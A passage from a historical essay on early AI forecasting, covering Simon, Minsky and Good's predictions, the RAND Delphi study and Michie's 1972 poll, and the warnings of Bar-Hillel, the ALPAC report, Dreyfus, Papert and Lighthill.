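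The lack of sales was still only modest evidence against AGI. Sound research can take decades to earn anything, as speech recognition did. One of the programs that Carnegie Mellon developed under Roberts's project led to Dragon Systems, which was founded in 1982 and released its first general-purpose program for continuous dictation in 1997. Private investors did not put substantial money into AI until the 1980s, when they backed expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh describes twentieth-century AI as government-funded and rarely used outside the laboratory, unlike today's investor-funded AI.

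## What researchers predicted and what the polls found

Officials and companies rarely predicted when machines would reach human-level intelligence, but several leading researchers did. Their forecasts are now the best-known evidence that early AI was overconfident. But some of these forecasts read differently in context, and a 1972 poll found the rest of the field much more cautious.

### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

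In a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon announced that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". As Muehlhauser points out, that claim has no date. But Simon allowed ten years for four narrower achievements:

- A computer would be the world chess champion.
- A computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem.
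- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about how such programs behave.

None of the four forecasts had come true by the end of 1967. The chess program Mac Hack had failed to win a game in its first tournament that January, and no program beat a world chess champion in a match until 1997. Programs had proved hundreds of known theorems by the deadline, but no important new one. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for decades.

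The music forecast is harder to judge because Simon did not say how many critics had to approve. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) named the Illiac Suite, from the University of Illinois, as perhaps the best computer music so far. One of the milder comments on the suite was that repeated hearings "tend to induce exasperation".

The prediction about psychology came closest to coming true. Simon and Feigenbaum had written a program that modelled how people memorise syllables. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used ideas from the General Problem Solver to predict which shares an investment officer would buy, and Burck reports that the program was astonishingly accurate, even about the number of shares. Both programs were real theories, but theories of this kind made up a small part of psychology.

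Simon still stood by all four predictions in 1964, three years before their 1967 deadline. According to the same article, no chess program could then play much better than an advanced novice. Anyone deciding how far to trust Simon's longer forecasts could already see that he had not adjusted the one prediction whose progress anybody could measure.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted it in 1965. On its face, this is a prediction of AGI by 1980, or by 1985 counting from the reprint, and it was wrong on either date.

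The passage around it is about jobs. Simon expected employers to divide work by comparative advantage, giving machines the tasks at which they most outperformed people and leaving the rest to people. If a machine does accounts ten times as fast as a clerk but lays bricks only twice as fast as a bricklayer, its owner does best to keep it on the accounts and hire people to lay bricks. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

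Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. That reading is a little generous. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so Simon could invoke it without withdrawing his technical claim. His use of it suggests that he expected some of these machines to be poor value compared with a person. Such machines would not meet Davidson's definition of AGI, which sets a limit on cost. Simon's forecast was badly wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he was not predicting the world without human work that the quotation suggests when read alone.

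### Minsky's forecasts

Minsky's early statements were more hedged than his reputation suggests. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but he had written only that it might, so his forecast was not strictly wrong.

He told Fortune in 1964 that a reasonable conversation with a computer might be possible in ten years, or in five with hard work, but that "if we loaf, we may never have it". Ten years later, SHRDLU could discuss a table of blocks, which falls well short of a reasonable conversation on most subjects. The magazine also reported his prediction that computers would be smarter than people "in many ways" within 30 years. This prediction is nearly impossible to score, because a machine that only does arithmetic is already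 smarter than people in one way.

By 1967 Minsky had stopped hedging. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. This is the clearest failed prediction in Minsky's own published writing, and it is much more useful as evidence than the shorter-term forecast that Life magazine later attributed to him.

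### Good's moving date

I. J. Good gave ranges as well as dates, revised them, and explained his reasoning. In 1962 he observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years involved human beings. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the cost of the lizard machine, and one that could match the infant Newton for slightly more. Once educated, he argued, that machine could design a larger and cheaper successor, and scientific progress would become explosive.

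By this argument, the game programs of the time were poor evidence, since Good's lizard was "totally unable to play draughts" (the British name for checkers). The argument's weakness is that the time a stage took to evolve might not show how hard it is to engineer. Good estimated the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
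|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and take over science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably before the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |

In 1959 he estimated that such a brain would take about 13 to 30 years to build, assuming anyone built one within a century. He thought that more likely than not, but left a substantial chance that it would take longer than 100 years. Writers who quote only his central date omit this condition.

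No such machine appeared by 1978, or by 2004, the end of Good's last range. His record would still have helped a forecaster in 1970, because between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved 16 years later, twice the time that had passed. The two forecasts describe slightly different machines, so the exact ratio means little. But after watching eight years of AI research, a well-informed optimist thought the goal was further away than before.

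### The Life article

The most extreme forecast of the period appears in Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person" (Life, 20 November 1970). According to Darrach, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Its skills would include reading Shakespeare, maintaining a car and playing office politics, and it would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach added that other researchers thought this too optimistic and commonly asked for 15 years.

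Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser found no surviving copy of it. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

There are good reasons to distrust the article. It misspells the robot Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also describes a robot that could travel the moon for months without instructions from Earth, which was far beyond Shakey's abilities. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach, recalled that the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never showed him a demonstration, although Darrach wrote as if he had watched one. Raphael also complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

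Raphael and Minsky had reputations to protect, so their word alone does not settle the matter. Minsky's other writing gives better grounds for doubt. In 1967 he had allowed a generation for the same goal. A month after the article, he and Papert sent ARPA the proposal in which they expected collecting everyday facts alone to take many years. Someone who expected a machine with average human intelligence by 1978 at the latest is unlikely to have written that.

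Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. This may be true, but the earliest record of Minsky endorsing the remark is from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying anything like it is from 1977. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Both men may therefore have remembered themselves as more cautious than they were. Neither the three-to-eight-year forecast nor the range of four to 400 years should count as Minsky's view.

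### Cautious forecasts from the same years

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, was publicly more cautious than the optimists. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next 10 or 20 years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neural networks in that time unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He thought the day when machines might outsmart people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. His views have held up much better than Simon's forecasts, and his reputation was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's.

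At a panel discussion in 1961, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories said he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce answered that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait. Optimists often argued, as Minsky did here, that a machine could do something in principle, which gave no information about when one would.

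Licklider also made a cautious forecast in 1960, before he joined ARPA. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily important thinking by themselves until 1980. He planned for a period of partnership between people and computers, allowing five years to develop it and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Samuel also took a middle position. He told Fortune that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. But he thought that in 20 years or so, business people might discuss their tasks with computers almost as they did with employees. This had not happened by 1984, so even a moderate like Samuel had greatly underestimated the difficulty of ordinary conversation.

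### The RAND study of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is a more systematic source than individual statements, which show what a few people chose to say. It came from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The method is meant to let people learn from one another without deferring to the most persuasive or senior person.

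The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels, including one on scientific breakthroughs and one on automation, each went through four rounds, with an average of 14.5 people per panel replying in each round. For each scientific breakthrough, the experts spread their probabilities over several future periods. The organisers then worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening, and reported the median of those years.

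The science panel gave reliable weather forecasts an even chance of arriving by 1975. It listed its predictions in order of date, with automated language translators before weather forecasts, so it expected machine translation by 1975 at the latest. But American funding for translation research collapsed two years after the study, and general translation programs did not become widely useful until decades later.

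The automation panel ranked 25 developments in the same way. Five of them involve machine intelligence and have had time to come true:

| Development | Place in the expected order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Language translator with correct grammar | 10th | Good enough for everyday use in major languages from the 2010s |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 14th | Experimental programs in the 1970s, but the wording sets no standard for success |
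| Widespread robot services, such as housework and refuse collection | 16th | Mostly narrow machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, from the 2000s |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 18th | Out of reach until the language models of the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 21st | Driverless taxis in some cities in the 2020s, but no automated highways |

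The IQ item is the closest to AGI. The panel defined understanding as the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. A machine could pass without being able to do most jobs, so even a correct forecast for this item would not have been a forecast of AGI. The experts expected household robots before a machine with a very high IQ score, but language models could take written tests while robots were still struggling with housework. Experts in 1964 seem to have judged housework easier for machines because people find it easier.

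A narrow range of answers from such a panel was weak evidence that the answers were right. The science panel first gave personality-changing drugs an even chance of being in widespread use by 2050. Two rounds later, the median date was 1983. Between those rounds, the organisers had reworded the question and the panel's membership had partly changed, so much of the 67-year shift had nothing to do with new evidence about drugs. Gordon and Helmer claimed only that considered group judgements were better than the unspoken guesses planners would otherwise rely on, not that their forecasts were reliable.

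### Michie's poll

The earliest known poll about human-level AI took place in 1972. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the opinions of British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. The main question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. The other questions were when the research would produce significant industrial benefits and when it would contribute to the study of the brain.

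According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected machines with adult-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (The figures total 101% because of rounding.) The first group's prediction failed in 1992 and the second's in 2022. The remaining 42% were right that it would take more than 50 years, but they gave no final date, so their prediction could not fail in the same way.

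Sources differ on the size of the poll. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* puts it at 67 people, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents. Michie describes a poll "among sixty-seven" scientists, but for one question he reports the views only of "those replying", which implies that some people skipped it. So 67 people were polled, and 63 may well have answered the question about human-level machines, but Michie gives no count for that question. The percentages don't help, because neither 63 nor 67 people can be divided into groups of 27%, 32% and 42% under ordinary rounding.

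How the poll was run matters more than the difference of four people. AI Impacts notes that Michie says little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody recorded how the organisers chose the 67, or how many others declined. Respondents appear to have had only five dates to choose from, so, as Grace suggests, someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded it up to 50. The poll did not ask how confident people were, so a firm belief in "50 years" counted the same as a guess.

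Even with these defects, the poll shows that not everyone in the field expected success within a generation. Grace takes the median answer as 50 years, longer than in almost all the surveys up to 2015, where the median was usually 30 to 40. The poll also counts against the joke that AI researchers have always said "20 years". *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that 15 to 25 years was the most common forecast among published predictions, but Michie's respondents were not writing for publication.

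About half of the respondents who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs considered the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave no date for human-level machines and admitted there was no objective basis for predicting progress. He did think that a primitive but complete working model of an intelligent system was "not very far off". It would have to form its own picture of its surroundings, make plans, recover from mistakes and learn from experience. Separate experimental programs could already do each of these to some degree, although learning general rules from examples was the least understood.

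In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) listed products that might result from AI research. Using the Delphi method, they asked AI experts to give two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for commercial use. This was a better design than a single question about human-level intelligence, because people can check whether a product is on sale. It also separated the first demonstration from practical use, a gap that had misled admirers of the microworld programs. The researchers described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, which is much closer to the poll results than to Simon's forecasts.

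### Why published forecasts ran ahead of the poll

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the people who published forecasts were unusual. Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than polls. The main collection of AI predictions contained only 11 others from before 1980, while a single poll covered more than 60 people. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers don't indicate how fast their writers expected the field to advance. Sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write about the subject, because a forecast of slow progress is dull.

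A minority view can look like the consensus if the people who hold it are more likely to publish. Suppose that 27 of every 100 researchers expect human-level machines within 20 years, as in the poll. If one in five of these optimists publishes a forecast, but only one in 25 of the others does, readers will see about eight forecasts, five of them optimistic.

The need for funding also encouraged exaggeration. In 1982 Patrick Winston, by then a leading figure at MIT, told Fortune that when money was scarce AI researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He was recalling the 1960s years later, but he was an insider with little to gain by admitting this.

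Another possible explanation is that researchers became more cautious between the famous forecasts, most of which date from 1957 to 1967, and the 1972 poll. Good certainly became more cautious, but his 1970 forecast still put an ultraintelligent machine only 24 years away, while the poll's median answer was 50 years for a machine merely as intelligent as an adult. The gap therefore remains even though the two predictions were made only two years apart and Good's was for a harder goal. One man's forecast is weak evidence, however, and the poll also included people on the edge of the field, who may have been less optimistic than those at its centre. Both explanations are probably partly right.

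Predicting a distant date could protect researchers from awkward questions, just as predicting a near one could attract money. In June 1972 ten researchers, including McCarthy and Michie, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. According to Powell (2023), they predicted risks but put off any action until the technology was more capable. Powell argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate. The poll is better evidence than the quotations, and would be even if all its answers were partly self-interested, mainly because it included people who would otherwise have said nothing.

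### What was available by the end of 1970

The 1970 forecaster could have read all the forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Good, though Good's latest date was very new. The 1964 Fortune article, the RAND study and the doubts of Shannon and Pierce were also available. The Life article appeared six weeks before the cut-off. A reader could have noticed that it got Turing's name wrong, but might not have heard of Minsky's denial. Michie's poll and the study by Firschein and colleagues came too late, in 1973.

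Most of the predictions had not yet reached their deadlines. The main exceptions were Simon's four predictions for 1967. They had failed, which was a good reason to distrust his date of 1980. The forecaster had no way to know that the famous optimists were a minority among their colleagues, but could have noticed how few people had published a date.

The forecaster could also have surveyed the researchers who hadn't published predictions. RAND had published its questionnaire method six years earlier, and the special interest group SIGART had roughly 600 members to write to. Even 50 replies would have given a better picture of expert opinion than all the published predictions.

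## Warnings on record: machine translation, Dreyfus and Lighthill

A survey in 1970 would have shown how opinion was divided, but not which side had the better reasons. Several critics had already published their reasons, and the failed boom in machine translation offered lessons. The field had lost most of its American funding less than 13 years after a celebrated demonstration.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

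On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials, ran the project with IBM. The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page, and Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, calls it probably the most influential publicity the field has ever received.

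The program had 250 dictionary entries, which covered word stems and endings, and six rules:

- Replace a word with its only English equivalent and keep the order.
- Swap two neighbouring words.
- Choose between two English meanings by checking the next word.
- Choose between two English meanings by checking the previous word.
- Leave a word out.
- Add an English word that has no Russian counterpart.

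Numerical codes in the dictionary determined which rule the computer applied. For example, Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order. The entry for the second Russian word carried the code 110, which made the computer search back for a word with the code 21. When it found one, it printed the pair in reverse order.

Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin later published 49 of the Russian sentences. Many follow a few patterns, such as stating that one substance is made from another (gasoline from crude oil, starch from potatoes). Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, notes that none was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses. The dictionary gave only the English meanings that these sentences needed, and never more than two for a word. The translations read well because the researchers had fitted the program and the sentences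 to each other.

Dostert said that computers might be translating in important fields of several languages within five years, or perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as 100 rules. He also told journalists that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its number of rules, so he was assuming that most new words would fit rules already written for others, which the demonstration had not tested.

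The limits were public from the start. Newspapers printed the size of the vocabulary, and Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flights. Within a week, an editorial in the Christian Science Monitor pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words. But the demonstration encouraged American agencies to fund large-scale research.

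Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that machine translation had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers worldwide in 1952, and that they spent little more than $10,000 that year. By the end of 1958, he put the number of researchers at 200 to 250 and that year's spending at about $3 million. This growth was among the strongest signals in early computing for anyone who took rising money and staff as a sign of coming success.

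### "The box was in the pen"

In 1951 MIT appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, to study the prospects of machine translation. The job was the first of its kind, and he organised the field's first conference the following year. In February 1959 he told the US Navy, which was sponsoring his work, that it was unreasonable to aim for fully automatic, high-quality translation.

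In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) supported his argument with a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and every competent reader of English immediately chooses the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

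Grammar can't settle the meaning, because "pen" is a noun in both senses. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched the field, thought that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for an intelligent reader, who knows that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen, a fact that no translation dictionary contained.

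When Bar-Hillel put this argument to colleagues, they first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them all, and nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to infer the right ones in the same circumstances as a person would.

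Bar-Hillel showed convincingly that good translation requires knowledge of the world as well as of language. He did not show that a machine could never have that knowledge, only that he could not imagine how. In 1970 SHRDLU managed a small version of what he had thought impossible, using facts about blocks that a person had listed for it. Minsky and Papert thought a similar list for ordinary life would need fewer than a million statements, while Bar-Hillel thought it would have no end. Language models now routinely interpret sentences like his without a handwritten encyclopedia.

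Bar-Hillel also explained why early success had misled so many people. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting every combination of meanings. If a program settles all but four words and leaves three choices for each, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain. The program seems to have done more than 99% of the work, but the remaining words are the ones that the easy methods could not settle. Bar-Hillel called this way of counting the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from earlier researchers. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and a few per cent to be impossible.

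He advised having a machine produce a rough translation and a person correct it. He warned against programs that always printed the most likely translation, because a reader might act on a smooth sentence that had the wrong meaning. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, agreed with the main points of his critique (Oettinger 1963). By then, two of the best-informed people in the field had publicly rejected its original goal.

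### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the government agencies that paid for this research asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its report of November 1966 concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. Even having people correct the machine's output, as Bar-Hillel had recommended, took slightly longer than translating the text from scratch and cost more.

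The committee saw no shortage of translators that would justify paying extra for machines. It also compared the output of later systems with the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read. Hutchins objects that the committee did not acknowledge how artificial the 1954 test had been. The comparison was unfair because the newer programs had to translate text that nobody had chosen to suit them. But it shows how badly a polished demonstration can mislead people about the quality to expect a few years later.

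ALPAC found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended further research on language and on tools to help human translators, but large-scale American funding for machine translation virtually ended. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million (roughly $170 million in 2026 dollars) on machine translation by 1964.

For a forecaster in 1970 this was better evidence than any critic's argument, because it compared machines with people on cost, speed and accuracy in real work. It was also narrow, because a program that translates badly at twice the price might improve as computers get cheaper, and ALPAC did not estimate when that would happen. Pierce, ALPAC's chairman, had already argued against McCarthy and Minsky in 1961, and he published his attack on speech recognition in 1969. Those warnings and the ALPAC report were therefore not three independent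 opinions, although the report's measurements did not depend on his views.

### Dreyfus on early success and later difficulty

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. According to Brey (2001), his brother Stuart worked at RAND, which hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess the work of Newell and Simon. In the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he argued that AI as a whole showed the same recurrent pattern as machine translation, with dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

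Chess was his most detailed example. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. Two years later Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program that was "not yet fully debugged", and Simon soon cited their experience with chess to support his ten-year predictions. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Meanwhile the mathematician Norbert Wiener was telling philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle of a game.

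Theorem proving had produced a similar exaggeration. Gelernter's geometry program had found a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, without drawing any extra lines. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice it. Dreyfus found the same proof in a history of mathematics, attributed to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Gelernter had also written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

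These examples are good evidence that researchers had overstated their results, but weaker evidence of a general law. Dreyfus applied the pattern to games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, then conceded that pattern recognition had never had a simple early success. Although he was the field's harshest critic, he also believed some of its publicity, repeating the story that Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

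### A man in a tree

In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that more work of the same kind will lead to an intelligent one. Dreyfus's targets included a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary, which Feigenbaum and Feldman's anthology presented as an important step towards programs that understand language.

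The tree analogy doesn't prove that AI researchers were on a route that would stop short of their goal. Dreyfus recognised that slower progress has two possible explanations. The work may get steadily harder along a continuous route, in which case more effort and faster computers will still help, or the route may end, in which case no amount of effort along it will be enough. A record of stalled programs is consistent with both. To argue for the second, he had to show that people solve problems in a way that the programs could not be extended to reproduce.

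Dreyfus described three abilities that he thought the programs lacked. One, which he called fringe consciousness, was the use of information that a person is not directly attending to. A chess player quoted by Newell and Simon first notices that an opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves believed that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus argued that the whole board made one area look interesting to the player, who could not have found the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender in turn. Programs could work through possible moves, which he called "counting out", but had no counterpart to the earlier step of noticing where to look.

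Another ability was telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a version of their problem solver that planned in outline before filling in the details. For this, they divided its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they had made this division themselves, before the program started. The General Problem Solver showed this weakness in the later 1960s, when people had to prepare each new task by hand.

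The remaining ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a scientist at a weapons test. The listener uses the situation to make the phrase only as exact as necessary. A program that needed an exact definition of every word would first have to settle the meaning of the context, which consists of other words that also need defining. Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or a painter's style required all three abilities together.

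### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert's long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), separates three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that existing programs were already close to the limit. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Every machine has limits, but knowing this doesn't help in planning research unless someone can say where they are.

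Papert also found technical errors. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. With about seven legal moves at each turn, that makes some 80 quadrillion sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 2,500 years. Dreyfus used this claim to explain why checkers suited computers and chess did not, but in practice programs for both games had to cut their search short.

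Papert's objection about the size of computers looks strongest today. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade", without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert added that most of the experiments were tiny, often the work of one person, and that many early programs probably played badly because of programming errors. He thought it made little sense to call intelligence enormously difficult and then treat the failure of such small efforts as a deep discovery.

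In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play the chess program Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART's newsletter printed the game under a line from Dreyfus's 1965 paper saying that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the time and made no prediction. He was right about that sentence, but the same paper put chess among the activities in which digital computers could have only limited success, so the loss counted against his broader argument. The loss had no bearing on whether computers would understand ordinary language.

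Papert was much less convincing when he denied that AI was stagnating. He compared it with aviation, where early inventors built whole aircraft and later engineers worked on specialised parts that could not fly alone. He argued that an amateur would mistake this maturity for failure. This can happen, but the same argument could be made about a field that really was stuck. Papert did not name a result that would count as stagnation, which an outsider needed to tell the two cases apart. He also wrote, two months after the deadline for Simon's 1967 predictions had passed, that the leaders of AI, and Simon in particular, were more likely to understate their achievements and prospects than to exaggerate them.

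Few outsiders could have assessed this reply in 1970, because Papert's memo was a draft marked not for distribution. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and when they did, they often misrepresented him in ways anyone could detect by checking his paper.

### Symbolic programs and digital computers

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each. This makes his paper easier to check against later results than most criticism of AI.

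| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's expectation in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned associations | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word dictionaries | Success | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, simple logic | Further success | Wang's programs had already mastered much of the logic, and a program became world checkers champion in 1994 |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Limited success, with people guiding the machine | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading go player in 2016 |
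| Activities without exact rules | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | No success on digital computers | Hand-written rules remained brittle, but neural networks on digital computers succeeded at much of this work |

Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI, which he made before SHRDLU or Cyc existed, has held up well. Programs built from explicit rules ran into trouble with context, relevance and everyday knowledge, largely for the reasons he gave. Winograd reached similar conclusions about SHRDLU in 1973 and 1974, and Cyc later showed how hard it was to write down common sense.

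Dreyfus mistakenly extended his argument from a style of programming to a type of machine. He wrote that significant progress in the two harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example. Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" as shorthand for one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Some passages support this charitable reading, but in the paper's conclusion Dreyfus looks forward to "non-digital automata", which refers to hardware.

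Dreyfus accepted the objection that a digital computer could in principle calculate what the brain does, since the brain obeys the laws of physics. But he dismissed this as useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He therefore considered only two kinds of program, one that follows explicit rules and one that simulates brain chemistry. He overlooked a third kind, which adjusts millions of numerical connections until its answers improve. Each calculation in such a program is exact, but no single one has to represent a rule or feature that a person could name.

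Hubert Dreyfus came close to seeing this. He quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose individual parts do not carry out "simple, easily described functions". Shannon also thought of this as a new kind of machine, but ordinary digital computers were later able to run such a system as software. Simple neural networks already existed in 1965, though they were far too small to settle the matter. Years later, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew the missing distinction, contrasting a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics, learning and the simulation of neurons.

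If Dreyfus was right only about symbolic programs, a forecaster would have to expect AGI to require another method, which might be 20 or 100 years away. If he was right about all digital computers, AGI would require hardware that nobody knew how to design. In 1972 he expanded the paper into a book whose title, *What Computers Can't Do*, still made the broader claim.

### The Lighthill report

Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, too late for the 1970 forecaster. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, a leading applied mathematician with no stake in AI, for an independent view. He divided the field into three categories and gave each a letter:

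- A, advanced automation, meant machines for definite practical jobs, such as reading printed characters or controlling industrial equipment.
- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, used programs to test theories in psychology and brain science.
- B, building robots, was supposed to be a bridge between the other two. It included general problem solving and machines that combined sight, movement and reasoning.

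Lighthill thought that A and C had worthwhile aims, although their results had often disappointed. Engineers and customers could judge A's automation, and psychologists and biologists could judge C's theories. He saw no such justification for B, which was meant to connect the other two and in his view had failed to do so. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. Programs worked when people gave them detailed knowledge of a small subject, but general methods broke down on larger subjects.

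John McCarthy answered that Lighthill's three categories left out his subject. He regarded AI as the study of problem solving, whether or not the results explained brains or ran factories, so it did not need to be a bridge between other fields. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work tried to control it. But he agreed that AI had serious faults, including the "look ma, no hands" style of research.

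Donald Michie, whose laboratory in Edinburgh had the most to lose, also disagreed that robot research was only a bridge. He thought that building a robot forced researchers to combine seeing, planning and acting, which they could avoid by writing separate programs. In a televised debate in 1973, Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Michie and McCarthy argued against him, and Michie showed film of Edinburgh's robot Freddy, which could assemble a toy from a heap of parts.

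McCarthy and Michie had the stronger argument about categories. A subject can be worth studying even if it has no immediate users in industry or biology, and Lighthill's scheme made it easy to credit each success to A or C and leave the failures in B. But neither reply showed that general methods would work on larger problems. Freddy's toy parts were another microworld, and the fact that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for 17 years did not mean they could control it.

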